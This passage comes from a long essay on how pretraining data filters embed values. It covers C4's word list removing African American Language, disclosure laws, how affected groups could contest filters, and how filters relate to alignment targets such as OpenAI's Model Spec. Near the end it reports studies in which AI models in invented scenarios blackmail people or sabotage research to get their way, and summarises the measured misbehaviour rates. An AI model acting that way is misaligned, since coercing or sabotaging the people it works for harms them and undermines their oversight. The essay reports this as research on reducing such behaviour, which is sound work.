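The figure is rough. Some of the other clusters contained hate speech, so more than 31% of the pages may have been harmful. If half were, the two errors would only need to be equally bad. The share could also be lower, because many people wouldn't count all sexual writing as harmful. A developer could get a better figure by asking a varied group of people to judge a few hundred removed pages, and would then have to say whether it accepts the result.

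The other figures also need notes. A full record would include the dialect detector's error rate, because the detector often makes mistakes. The rates for mentions of people come from a different crawl, and Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the list to single sentences, while C4's rule removes entire pages, including every other name on them. On the same text, C4's rule would therefore remove at least as many mentions of each group, and probably more.

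Google could easily complete the last two rows if it kept notes. Outsiders can measure what a filter removes, but they can't tell from the corpus whether anyone considered a less restrictive rule or whether anyone who writes in AAL had a say. Those answers are the most direct evidence of whether developers deliberate about values.

### Would such records do more harm than good?

#### Trade secrets

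Companies have an interest in keeping some details secret. Li and colleagues found that changing only a quality filter's reference texts can raise a model's benchmark scores considerably. A company that has found better reference texts has probably paid for many experiments, and a competitor could copy the result without paying for them. xAI similarly argues that even a partial account of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

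Most of the record would be of little use to rivals, who couldn't rebuild a classifier from a few removal rates, a statement of purpose and the name of whoever approved it. The argument for secrecy is even weaker for harm filters, since a list of slurs is unlikely to give a company much of an advantage. xAI has challenged California's training data transparency law, AB2013, but the state's lawyers say the company hasn't identified any specific trade secret the law would make it publish. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law "modest on its face".

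A reasonable compromise would be to give regulators the reference texts and exact threshold confidentially and publish everything else. The public would then have to trust removal rates that it couldn't check, so an independent auditor would need access to the filter. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, opposes letting companies decide what outsiders may know. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that transparency laws can break up "information monopolies" and help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

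#### Evasion

Publishing a filter can also help people get around it. Anyone who has the FineWeb-Edu classifier can rewrite a page until it passes, and some writers already disguise blocklisted words with asterisks. Propagandists who want their articles in training data have more reason than most to do this.

This risk applies only to later corpora built with the same filter, since nobody can use a description of the filter to get text into a finished corpus. Removal rates by dialect would barely help propagandists, so a developer could publish those at once and the code later. Filters for weapons instructions may need to stay confidential permanently, though a developer could still report how much ordinary chemistry text they remove.

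#### Paperwork nobody reads

Existing forms offer some support for the complaint that records would be empty paperwork. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent reports adopt standard documentation forms but fill them with generic descriptions. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that the EU has no central register of summaries and that nobody audits the answers. Providers also report only whether they used a type of source, not how much of their data came from it. AIAL reports that finding the summaries was the hardest part of its work, and it lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which it couldn't find one.

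A record can be useful even if few people read it. One team's audit of C4 produced the dialect figures above, and later researchers have built on it. Numbers are also harder than descriptions to replace with stock phrases. A developer can write "filtered for quality and safety" without explaining further, but if it reports removing 42% of the text in one dialect and 6% in another, it will probably have to explain the difference.

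Legal deadlines seem to make companies publish something. Before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Maynard found no summaries from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI, but AIAL now lists summaries from all three. Those summaries mostly received middling grades, which suggests that a deadline alone doesn't produce detail. A regulator could ask every developer to run its filters on the same public collection of texts, with known dialects and subjects, and report how much the filters remove. Developers might adjust their filters to do well on that collection, so the regulator would need to keep some texts private and change them regularly. The European Commission plans to revise its template if experience shows a need, and could add such a test without requiring anyone to publish a filter.

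## How those left out could challenge a filter

Suppose speakers of a dialect object that a filter removes a much larger share of their text than of other people's. The developer might reply that more of the text in that dialect was spam, that few people write in it online, or that the finished model understands it well enough. Each reply depends on a different view of what the speakers are owed, so judging the challenge requires a standard.

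### Four standards that conflict

At least four standards are plausible:

- Population share: a group's writing makes up the same share of the corpus as the group does of the population.
- Equal wrongful removal: the filter removes the same percentage of harmless pages in every dialect.
- Equal performance: the finished model works equally well for users of every dialect.
- Faithful portrayal: the text in a dialect gives a true picture of how its speakers use it.

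The idea of faithful portrayal comes from Deas and colleagues, who judge the quality of text in African American Language (AAL) by how authentically it reflects native speakers' language and culture. By that measure, an advertisement that imitates AAL is poor data even if it is fluent and inoffensive.

An invented example shows how the standards conflict. In one country, 80% of people speak dialect A and 20% speak dialect B. Speakers of B post less, so the web has 900,000 pages in A and 100,000 in B. Spammers often imitate B in sexual advertisements, so 30% of B's pages are harmful, compared with 10% of A's. A harm filter is equally accurate for both dialects, removing 90% of the harmful pages and 10% of the harmless ones in each.

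| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 80% | 20% |
| Pages before filtering | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless pages kept | 729,000 | 63,000 |
| Harmful pages kept | 9,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of the filtered corpus | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| Harmful share of the pages kept | 1.2% | 4.5% |

The filter satisfies equal wrongful removal, but B's share of the corpus falls from 10% to 8.2%, though B makes up 20% of the population. To raise B's share to 20% by cutting A, the developer would have to discard another 474,000 of A's pages. A would then have lost 68% of its harmless pages, compared with 10% for B. The developer could instead use each remaining B page about 2.8 times, but that would also repeat the spam among those pages.

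The filter doesn't achieve faithful portrayal either, because B's remaining pages are nearly four times as likely to be harmful as A's. To bring the harmful share of B's remaining pages down to 1.2%, the filter would have to catch at least 97% of B's spam. A filter that strict would normally remove more of B's harmless pages too, which would break equal wrongful removal. The conflict arises because the two dialects have different true rates of harmful text. In 2017, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a proof of a closely related result for scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend.

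Equal performance depends on how much text a model needs to learn a dialect. If 40,000 pages of B were enough, the developer could discard another 26,000 at random without worsening the model for B's speakers. B would have lost 45% of its harmless pages and would make up only 5% of the corpus. The developer could also have a language model translate A's pages into B, which might raise test scores but would add imitations of B to the corpus.

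The best standard for challenging a filter is probably whether it wrongly removes harmless pages at the same rate for every group, because the filter controls that rate. Whether a group's share of the data matches its share of the population also depends on who posts online and which population is counted. The 30 million or so speakers of AAL are about 9% of Americans but only about 2% of the world's English speakers. Equal model performance across groups may matter most to users, but a developer can achieve it while discarding most of what a group has written. The main difficulty with comparing wrongful removal rates is that someone has to decide which pages are harmless.

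### Disagreement within a community

Speakers of a dialect are the obvious people to make that decision, but they often disagree with each other. Deas and colleagues measured agreement among their three AAL-speaking annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.747 for whether a text contained AAL and 0.619 for whether a native speaker had probably written it, but only 0.188 for whether a language model could appropriately produce it and −0.021 for whether it was stereotyped.

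The two low figures are imprecise because each pair of annotators had only about 14 texts in common for those questions. The researchers also left "appropriate" and "stereotype" largely undefined because they wanted the annotators' own views. Clearer definitions might have produced more agreement, but people who speak the same dialect can also disagree about whether a song lyric demeans them.

Challengers could deal with disagreement among readers by reporting how many would keep each page and why, as Stranisci and colleagues did in their audit. Their two readers agreed on 85% of decisions, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Both readers wanted to keep most sentences, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance. The readers' written reasons let a third person judge the disputed cases.

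Challengers would not need to read much to detect that a filter treats dialects differently. If it removes 20% of harmless pages in one dialect and 10% in another, they would need about 200 harmless pages in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few volunteers could read that many in a week, but they would also need to be able to run the filter.

#### What AAL speakers want from a chatbot

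In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium and heavy AAL. Twelve university students who regularly use AAL rated these versions and one in White Mainstream English (WME). The WME version scored best on every measure, with especially large leads on trustworthiness and on how well it suited the chatbot's role, such as doctor or teacher. This seems at first to weaken the case for including AAL.

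The students may have been rejecting a poor imitation. The heavy versions relied on respelling words to suggest an accent, and raters said most of the models sounded like a young man, not the intended middle-aged woman. The results also changed when the chatbots spoke aloud, with eight students preferring an African American voice. The best-rated version combined that voice with WME wording. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (2024) cites an experiment by Liao and He with therapy chatbots, in which African Americans had the strongest preference of any racial group for a chatbot of their own race. People may therefore want a chatbot to resemble them in some ways but not in others.

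Finch and colleagues drew their raters from one university and had them judge finished conversations instead of talking to the chatbots themselves. Even if the result holds more widely, it doesn't justify removing AAL from a corpus. A patient who writes "I been had this cough" means the cough began long ago, and may want a chatbot to understand that but answer in WME. A model needs AAL in its training data to understand the sentence, whereas post-training can set the style of its answers.

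### The claim to be left out

Some people would rather keep their text out of a corpus entirely. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more AAL without its speakers' consent could threaten their privacy and spread misrepresentations of them. Indigenous peoples have developed a more demanding objection, called Indigenous data sovereignty, which holds that a people has the right to govern data about its members, lands and culture. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance summarised it in 2019 in the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

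Authority to control goes further than individual consent. If an anthropologist recorded a ceremony decades ago with one singer's permission, the singer's people may still object to a company training on the transcript. Copyright may not help them, because it often belongs to whoever made the recording.

Software for honouring such claims already exists. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) describes Mukurtu, a system in which Indigenous communities store their own photographs and documents. Contributors label items in their own vocabulary, flag sensitive ones and specify who may see, use or circulate them. A web crawl usually records none of this, so a filter cannot act on it.

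A filter can violate both of a community's claims at once by dropping text the community wants others to read and keeping text it wants to protect. Suppose a museum's website describes a restricted ceremony in formal English, while members of the community discuss their daily lives on a forum in their own variety of English. A quality filter would probably keep the museum's page and drop the forum, so the model would learn from the description of the ceremony but not from the members' own writing.

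Leaders who can exclude text on behalf of a whole people could also silence its dissenters. A woman who writes online about violence in her community may want strangers to read her account even if her leaders don't. A people's claim to control text seems strongest for shared and restricted material, such as ceremonies, and weakest for a member's own published opinions.

Excluding material is also difficult in practice. A developer can block a museum's site but will miss copies elsewhere, just as a list of official Chinese sites would have missed most copies of state propaganda. Asking individual writers for permission is harder still. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) calls it "next to impossible" to identify the people whose writing is in a crawl and ask for their consent.

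### Procedures for giving outsiders a say

Members of BigScience, a year-long workshop that began in May 2021, built ROOTS, the training corpus of the multilingual model BLOOM. The workshop gathered over a thousand researchers from 60 countries. Jo and Gebru suggest a different approach, based on professional archives, where staff decide what to collect under written rules. Developers can also ask the general public. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI.

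| Procedure | Who can object | What they need | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | Researchers who join the workshop | Fluency in a language and examples of what a filter removes | Sources, word lists and thresholds, before training |
| Professional archives | Anyone who can bring a complaint to an ethics panel | The archive's stated mission and its records of what it rejected | The collection, or an archivist's professional membership |
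| Collective Constitutional AI | Members of the public who are invited | An opinion | The principles used in post-training |

#### Community choice in ROOTS

Participants chose and documented the sources of 62% of ROOTS, partly at events with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. The other 38% came from a web crawl. Fluent speakers of each language set the thresholds for filtering the crawl, using a tool that showed them which documents each setting would remove. The filters removed 5% of the Basque documents, 17% of the English and 49% of the Bengali.

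The word lists were much narrower than C4's. Laurençon and colleagues told contributors to list only words that appear in pornography and always have a sexual meaning. Contributors had to leave out all insults, words for race or sexual orientation, and words with a medical, scientific or everyday use. The filter removed a page only if listed words made up too large a share of it, whereas C4's filter removed any page containing a single listed word. It removed about 1% of documents in each language, compared with 8% for C4's list. It would almost certainly have kept the forum post about breastfeeding.

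According to *BLOOM* (2022), the project's filters also used a different definition of "quality": text "written by humans for humans," regardless of its content or grammar. The builders wanted people to judge content when choosing sources, because people can be held accountable for their choices.

Participation did not produce balanced data. African languages, not counting Arabic, supplied 0.4 of the roughly 1,340 gigabytes of text in human languages, or 0.03%. The builders also dropped any website with less than two megabytes of text left after cleaning, which falls hardest on small communities. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus still over-represents privileged voices and varieties of language. The people making the decisions were mostly researchers, so a farmer who spoke Bengali had no more say over the Bengali threshold than over C4's.

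#### What archives do differently

An archive begins with a mission statement. In one that Jo and Gebru quote, an alliance of archives in inland Southern California promises particular attention to groups "underrepresented in the historical record". Challengers can hold an archive to such a statement. If a developer had promised to collect everyday English from every part of American society, a filter that removed over a third of the AAL documents would be hard to defend.

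Archivists also record what they reject and why. At the Hoover archives in California, committees set the mission and the collecting policy, and professional curators apply them to particular collections and documents. Many professional associations have panels that investigate alleged breaches of their code of ethics, and archivists who break the code can lose their membership. These rules give archivists some protection against an employer who wants to skip proper procedure.

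A committee could review the few dozen rules that sort web pages, since nobody could review billions of pages one at a time. It could read a sample of what each rule removes before approving it, and keep a record of the decision. Jo and Gebru acknowledge that these practices add cost and delay. They also note that when libraries and archives have pooled their resources, critics have complained of bureaucracy and unequal power between members.

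#### Asking the public

Collective Constitutional AI reached people unlikely to join a research workshop. Its organisers kept proposals that won agreement across groups of voters, and Anthropic trained a model to follow the resulting constitution. About half of that constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model did as well as a standard version on tests of language and mathematics, and it showed less stereotyping on a test of social bias.

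The exercise influenced post-training but didn't change the corpus. Participants could ask for a model that respects AAL speakers, but they couldn't restore text that would help the model understand them. No similar exercise appears to have let a cross-section of the public set a pretraining filter. A developer could run one by showing participants a few hundred pages near the filter's threshold and asking which to keep.

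Voting is a poor safeguard for small groups, though. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, about 90 would speak AAL and perhaps ten would be transgender. If the panel voted on whether to keep transgender people's forum posts, almost none of the voters would be transgender. A fairer panel would give the affected group extra seats, or let it send a decision back for review.

### When a machine makes the judgment

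Challengers have fewer people to argue with if a language model does the rating. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 widely cited papers on aligning AI with human values. In 91% of them, the researchers did not specify which group's values they meant, and only 29 papers reported how many people had rated the models' answers. Some researchers had replaced human raters with machine-written data and language models as judges because they considered people slow, expensive or unreliable. Smart and colleagues warn that this trend may close off other ways of contesting values.

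The 91% is approximate, since the reviewers' agreement on whether a paper named a group was fairly low (an average kappa of 0.30). The review covers alignment research, not filters, but the concern also applies to FineWeb-Edu, whose filter was trained on a Llama model's ratings. An AAL speaker who thinks human annotators misread a page can ask the developer to recruit annotators who know the dialect. If a model made the mistake, the developer can switch to another, but that one may have learned the same prejudice from much of the same web text.

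Automatic rating also has an advantage for challengers, because repeating it costs far less than repeating the work of hundreds of human annotators. A critic could take FineWeb-Edu's published instructions, add a sentence saying that dialect should not affect the score, and rate 1,000 AAL pages with and without that sentence. This test is possible only because Hugging Face published its instructions and used a model that others can download. If a company uses a private model with secret instructions, critics can't repeat the rating, and they have no annotators to question either.

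### A separate model for each community

If people can't agree on a filter, each community could filter its own corpus and train a model on it. A conservative religious group could exclude all sexual writing, while a sexual health charity kept it. This approach also suits communities that want to control restricted material themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech recognition from recordings that Māori speakers contributed, and has kept control of them.

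Most communities have too little text of their own to train a large language model. C4 has about 280,000 documents that a detector labelled AAL. At C4's average document length, they would contain about 120 million tokens, less than a four-thousandth of what Tice and colleagues used for each of their fairly small models. A community's model would therefore have to learn mostly from a shared corpus, and whoever filtered that corpus would still influence the model.

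Even a well-funded community model would not protect people from models that others choose. An AAL speaker could use a model built for AAL at home, but an employer screening their job application or a hospital summarising their medical notes would probably use a general-purpose one. Separate models could also worsen blind spots, since the partisan models that Feng and colleagues trained differed in which hate speech they detected best.

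Separate models would not settle disagreements within a community either. Someone would have to set the religious group's threshold, and a gay member might object to it as strongly as any outsider. Community models make the most sense as an addition to a general model that its developer still has to defend.

### What can change once a model is trained

Disclosure laws in the EU and California can help people find out about a filter, but they don't entitle anyone to have it changed. Even if a challenge persuades the developer to change the filter, it may come too late for the current model, because the developer can't simply add the missing pages to a model that has already been trained.

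The developer can train the model further on text in the dialect that the filter removed. Tice and colleagues found that text about well-behaved AI had a lasting effect even when they added it only at the end of base training. That suggests late additions might also repair some of a filter's damage, although nobody has shown this for a dialect. People who speak the dialect would need to check the added text for imitations.

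Taking text out is harder because, although a developer can train a model not to repeat a ceremonial song, the only sure way to remove the song's influence is to train a new model without it. That would be extremely expensive for a large commercial model, so the realistic remedy is usually to leave the song out of the next model's training data.

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by inviting challenges before training starts. They could release a sample of removed pages, give affected groups a month to respond, and publish their reasons for rejecting any objection. BigScience's volunteers could change a threshold as soon as they saw what it removed, because training had not started.

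## Reconciling filters with stated alignment targets

Critics can try to hold a developer to its published alignment target, a written statement of how its model should behave, just as they can hold an archive to its mission statement. But alignment targets describe a model's answers, while filters act on its training text, so someone has to work out what the target implies for that text.

### What the targets cover

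OpenAI's target is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) has a section called "Uphold fairness", which neither users nor companies building on the model can override. When the assistant helps people make decisions, it should not discriminate by "demographic details or protected traits" unless the law or the context requires it. It should also apply the same standards in similar situations. In one example, the assistant gives Mike 5 out of 5 for a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, and giving Maria 4.5 for the same proof would be a violation.

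By default, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each position on political and moral questions, and divide its attention according to how much acceptance and evidence each position has. It should still call slavery and genocide wrong. Users can ask for a one-sided argument, but the assistant must never pursue an agenda of its own, and OpenAI counts "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as a way of doing so. OpenAI revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of the changes in *Model Release Notes* cover matters such as teenage users and false premises, but not fairness.

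OpenAI deliberately keeps training methods out of its Model Spec. Its article *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as "an interface, not an implementation", because methods may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. That is reasonable, but it leaves the people who build filters without instructions. Critics can still cite OpenAI's commitment, in the same article, to treat training that teaches behaviour contrary to the Spec as "a serious bug". The commitment makes no exception for pretraining. However, OpenAI may fix such a bug by changing either the behaviour or the Spec, so a company could in principle keep an unfair filter and weaken the fairness clause.

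Anthropic's stated target is its constitution for Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes using a language model to write documents and stories based on the constitution, then training models on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. The target therefore already affects Anthropic's training data, though by adding text rather than filtering it.

Developers rarely explain how they chose their targets. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed three years of papers, technical reports and system cards for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. All six aim at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Researchers at Anthropic proposed this trio in 2021, partly because it was "simple and memorable". For half the families, the documents never state who chose the objectives. Chalkidis infers that the development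 team usually did, on its employer's behalf.

Guidance on handling conflicting objectives is also scarce, and it can change within one project. For an early GPT model, OpenAI asked the people labelling training data to prioritize helpfulness, but asked those evaluating the finished model to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. Chalkidis found that newer reports disclose much less than early ones.

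The Model Spec is more informative than the reports in this survey. It ranks instructions by who gives them, and the model should default to inaction if two of the highest-ranking principles conflict. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company also surveyed over 1,000 people around the world and adopted changes where their views differed from the Spec. By contrast, OpenAI's public summary of its training data doesn't define the "quality" and "safety" it filters for.

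### Support, contradiction and open questions

To see how a filter relates to a target, imagine training the same model with and without the filter and comparing the results.

| Relation | What the filter does to the finished model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the target | Brings it closer to the behaviour the target describes | Removing instructions for making weapons |
| Contradicts the target | Moves it further from that behaviour | Removing harmless text in a dialect, if the model then treats its speakers worse |
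| Settles something the target leaves open | Changes its behaviour from one acceptable kind to another | Removing parents' informal advice about babies |

The Model Spec rules out helping anyone make biological or nuclear weapons, and there is good evidence that filters can support this rule. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which filtering out text on such weapons cut harmful capabilities by 33% and left general performance intact. It also cites another study in which the protection from filtering survived later training designed to undo it.

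C4's word list may conflict with the fairness clause. It removed a far larger share of the documents labelled African American Language (AAL) than of those labelled White-aligned English. If a model trained on C4 gave a lower mark to a correct proof because the student explained it in AAL, the model would be treating similar cases differently. Dialect may not be a protected trait, but it is irrelevant to marking a proof, and under the Spec the assistant should ignore irrelevant details too. Nobody has tested whether the word list causes this kind of unequal treatment.

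A filter can settle something the target leaves open. Under the Spec, the assistant should give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidence, but doctors and parents may differ on, for example, whether a baby should sleep in its parents' bed. A filter that keeps formal articles and drops forum posts would make the doctors' view seem more widely shared. Two models trained on different corpora could therefore both follow the Spec and still describe the balance of opinion differently.

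A single filter can relate to a target in all three ways. C4's blocklist reduces toxic output, but it also removes a lot of text in African American Language and pages on infant care. A developer therefore can't answer a complaint about dialect by pointing to lower toxicity.

### Testing a harm filter against a fairness clause

Suppose a developer wants to check its harm filter against a clause like OpenAI's. The figures for its filter below are invented.

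The developer first has to turn the clause into a testable requirement. For a harm filter, harmless pages in AAL and in White Mainstream English (WME) are similar cases, so the filter should remove them at similar rates. The finished model should answer the same question equally well in either variety. The developer allows a gap of up to three percentage points on each measure. Other standards of fairness would lead to other requirements, and no filter can meet them all. Because the tolerance is a value judgment, the developer should publish it before seeing any results.

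Next, speakers of each variety identify 500 harmless pages written in it, and the developer runs the filter on all 1,000. The filter removes 90 of the AAL pages (18%) and 30 of the WME pages (6%). The gap is 12 points, with a margin of error of about four points, so the filter clearly fails.

The right remedy depends on what the filter removed. Suppose the crawl contains 100,000 harmless AAL pages and 20,000 harmful ones, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones. The developer could keep the filter and train on each remaining AAL page 1.15 times on average. Or it could raise the threshold for AAL until the filter removes only 6% of the harmless pages, though the filter would then catch fewer of the harmful ones, say 75%.

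| | Harmless AAL pages, counting repeats | Harmful AAL pages, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Current filter | 82,000 | 2,000 |
| Current filter, remaining pages repeated | 94,000 | 2,300 |
| Higher threshold for AAL | 94,000 | 5,000 |

According to the table, repeating pages gives the same amount of harmless text with less than half as much abuse, but it only adds copies of what the filter already kept. That is good enough if the 90 removed pages are much like the others. If many of them are first-hand accounts of racist abuse that quote the insults, copies of other pages would not replace them, and the developer should raise the threshold or, if there is time, retrain the classifier on more harmless AAL.

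Say the developer raises the threshold. It then trains two small models that differ only in this respect, gives both the same post-training, and asks them the same questions in AAL and WME. The number of questions matters. Elle found that wording a reasoning problem in AAL lowered accuracy by about three points. Suppose a model gets 8% of the questions right only in WME and 5% right only in AAL. To have an 80% chance of detecting that three-point gap, the developer needs

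(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.08 + 0.05 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,125

questions. Detecting a one-point gap would take about 10,000. OpenAI has released a set of tests for the Model Spec, but it covers as many clauses as possible with a small number of examples, so it would probably miss a gap of this size.

The developer also has to measure toxic output again, since the new threshold let in 3,000 more harmful pages. If the gap between AAL and WME is just as large in both models, the filter was probably not the main cause, and the developer should look at its data sources. If neither model has a gap, the original filter didn't violate the target, which concerns only how the model behaves. AAL speakers could still object that the developer threw away their harmless writing, but they would have to appeal to another standard.

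### Alternatives to deleting pages

Choosing only between keeping and removing a page is crude, and researchers have proposed several alternatives. Young suggests showing a model two pages at a time and asking which better fits a written constitution. The developer would then multiply each page's chance of appearing in training by the share of comparisons it wins. Useful but risky text, such as some chemistry, would become rarer without disappearing.

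Young presents no experiments, but envisages repeating the procedure, which would make it less gentle. Suppose the model that compares the pages is slightly prejudiced against AAL, so that AAL pages win 45% of their comparisons while the average page wins 50%. After one round, AAL has 90% of its original weight relative to the average page. If the win rates stay the same, it has 35% after ten rounds, and most of the dialect has been removed.

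A more precise method acts on single tokens. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Coalson and colleagues estimated how much each piece of training text pushed a small model towards toxic output. Removing the worst 10% of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but worsened perplexity by 21%. The document scores were misleading because they reflected common words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages.

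Coalson and colleagues instead penalised clusters of the most harmful tokens, about 2% of the total, during training. In models of up to a billion parameters, this cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency.

Token-level methods could suit the communities that lose most from word lists. In the forum post about breastfeeding, a crude version might suppress the word "nipples", but the model would still learn from the midwife's advice. A page on which people use a reclaimed slur would keep everything but the slur. Still, the method could suppress the community's own use of the slur along with its use as an insult, and the study didn't measure effects by dialect. Matlin and colleagues add that the study used the same corpus throughout, so the token selection may not transfer to other text. The method also may not beat token classifiers that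 use less compute, such as one by Rathi and Radford (2026), once the compute for finding the tokens is included.

Developers can also keep a doubtful page and add a comment that judges it. Minder and colleagues inserted roughly this kind of comment into their corpus, which made the finished model less likely to take risky actions. A comment on a page of racist abuse could explain what is wrong with it, so that the model learns to recognise abuse along with a reason not to produce it. Commenters can still misjudge AAL, but the page stays in the corpus and others can correct the comment.

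#### Documents about the target

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training on documents about Claude's constitution changes how a model behaves in invented situations where an AI can blackmail someone or sabotage research to get its way. Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In their experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

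In their experiment with stories, Kutasov and colleagues started from a base model, as Tice and colleagues did. That fits Brazilek and Tidmarsh's suggestion that the effects of such documents last better when a model trains on them before post-training rather than after it, when the animal-welfare documents were used.

Documents about a target could be a poor remedy for a filter's damage, though. A thousand essays on treating AAL speakers fairly might stop a model from thinking less of a patient who writes "I been had this cough", but they would not teach it what the sentence means. To teach that, the developer would have to restore text written in AAL, perhaps during midtraining, when the corpus is smaller and each document has more influence.

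### Where should values enter training?

These remedies are part of a larger dispute over whether to keep the pretraining corpus broad and add values afterwards, or to build the alignment target into the corpus from the start.

Part of the case for waiting until post-training is that people can see and revise what goes in. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small, deliberate effort can do. Over about a year, seven specialists in fields such as Islamic ethics and law questioned existing models and looked for answers that conflicted with their written framework. Under the framework, a model should distinguish scholarly consensus from legitimate disagreement and not force a single answer where the tradition allows a choice. The specialists produced about 2,800 example answers and 5,400 pairs of better and worse ones.

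In blind comparisons on 150 new questions, experts preferred the model trained on the example answers in 51.3% of judgments and the same model without that training in 14.4%. Adding the pairs made no statistically significant difference. Standard tests showed no broad loss of ability.

A community that dislikes the result can write a different set of 2,800 answers, which is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Many organisations have no other option, because they build on open models whose training corpus they can't change. A broad corpus also keeps the text a model needs to recognise abuse and understand people who disagree with its makers.

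The main argument for starting earlier is that post-training can't cover every situation. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where post-training leaves gaps. In their blackmail scenario, the model may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as science fiction would. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more in a similar test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

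Training directly against the problem produced narrow results. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, but even that improvement may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

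Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same post-training. After pretraining and before alignment training, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a model specification. Two models given identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed. Sencar and colleagues, who work on post-training, accept that alignment "does not begin from a blank slate".

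#### Does early alignment remove the problem?

Young makes the most ambitious case for building a target into the corpus. A developer would train a model, have it score every document against a constitution, remove those above a threshold, train a new model on the rest, and repeat until no document scores above the threshold. The process must stop because each round only removes documents from a finite set. If every round removes a share *p* of the remaining harmful text, the share left after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 50%, three rounds would leave 12.5%.

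Young argues that this would make models easier to oversee, because people can read a sample of documents but can't yet interpret a model's internals. The final corpus would also be consistent, in that a model trained on it would approve of everything in it. But Young acknowledges that a consistent corpus may still conflict with human values, and that a vague or mistaken constitution would produce a corpus with the same faults.

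The formula also assumes that each new model judges pages differently from the last. A filter that judges every page exactly as before will remove nothing in the second round, since every page it would reject is already gone. A model that judges differently can catch pages the last one missed, but it can also wrongly remove pages the last one correctly kept. If every round wrongly removes 5% of the remaining harmless WME pages and 15% of the remaining harmless AAL pages, 77% of the harmless WME pages survive five rounds, but only 44% of the harmless AAL pages do.

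That gap might widen over time. Young expects a model trained on clean sources, such as Wikipedia and textbooks, to recognise harmful text because it is unlike the training data. AAL would also be unlike that data, and so would a tired parent's forum post. As each round of filtering made the dialect rarer, it would look more unusual to the next model. The auditors would not notice the problem by sampling the final corpus, since every page in their sample would be acceptable. They would have to read the rejected pages. Young suggests that researchers read these too, but to learn what models classify as harmful.

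Filtering the corpus to match a stated target therefore gives more power to whoever writes the constitution and chooses the model that applies it. Keeping the corpus broad doesn't remove that power, because a developer who leaves values to post-training still has to discard most of the web. Calling the remainder "broad" makes it easier to avoid examining how it was selected.

The two positions are easier to reconcile when developers add text instead of removing it. Kutasov and colleagues added documents and found that teaching principles and showing good behaviour worked best together. A developer could do both without removing AAL, forum posts or unpopular opinions from the corpus. Whoever writes the added documents gains influence over the model, but outsiders can read and criticise a constitution far more easily than they can work out which kinds of text a classifier favours.

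Developers will still need filters, and an alignment target could cover them without prescribing a method. For example, OpenAI could promise that no harm filter's rate of wrongly removing pages will differ by more than three percentage points between any two dialects. The Model Spec already contains commitments about training, including one not to optimise a model's responses for revenue, and a limit on wrongful removals would be easier to check than that one.
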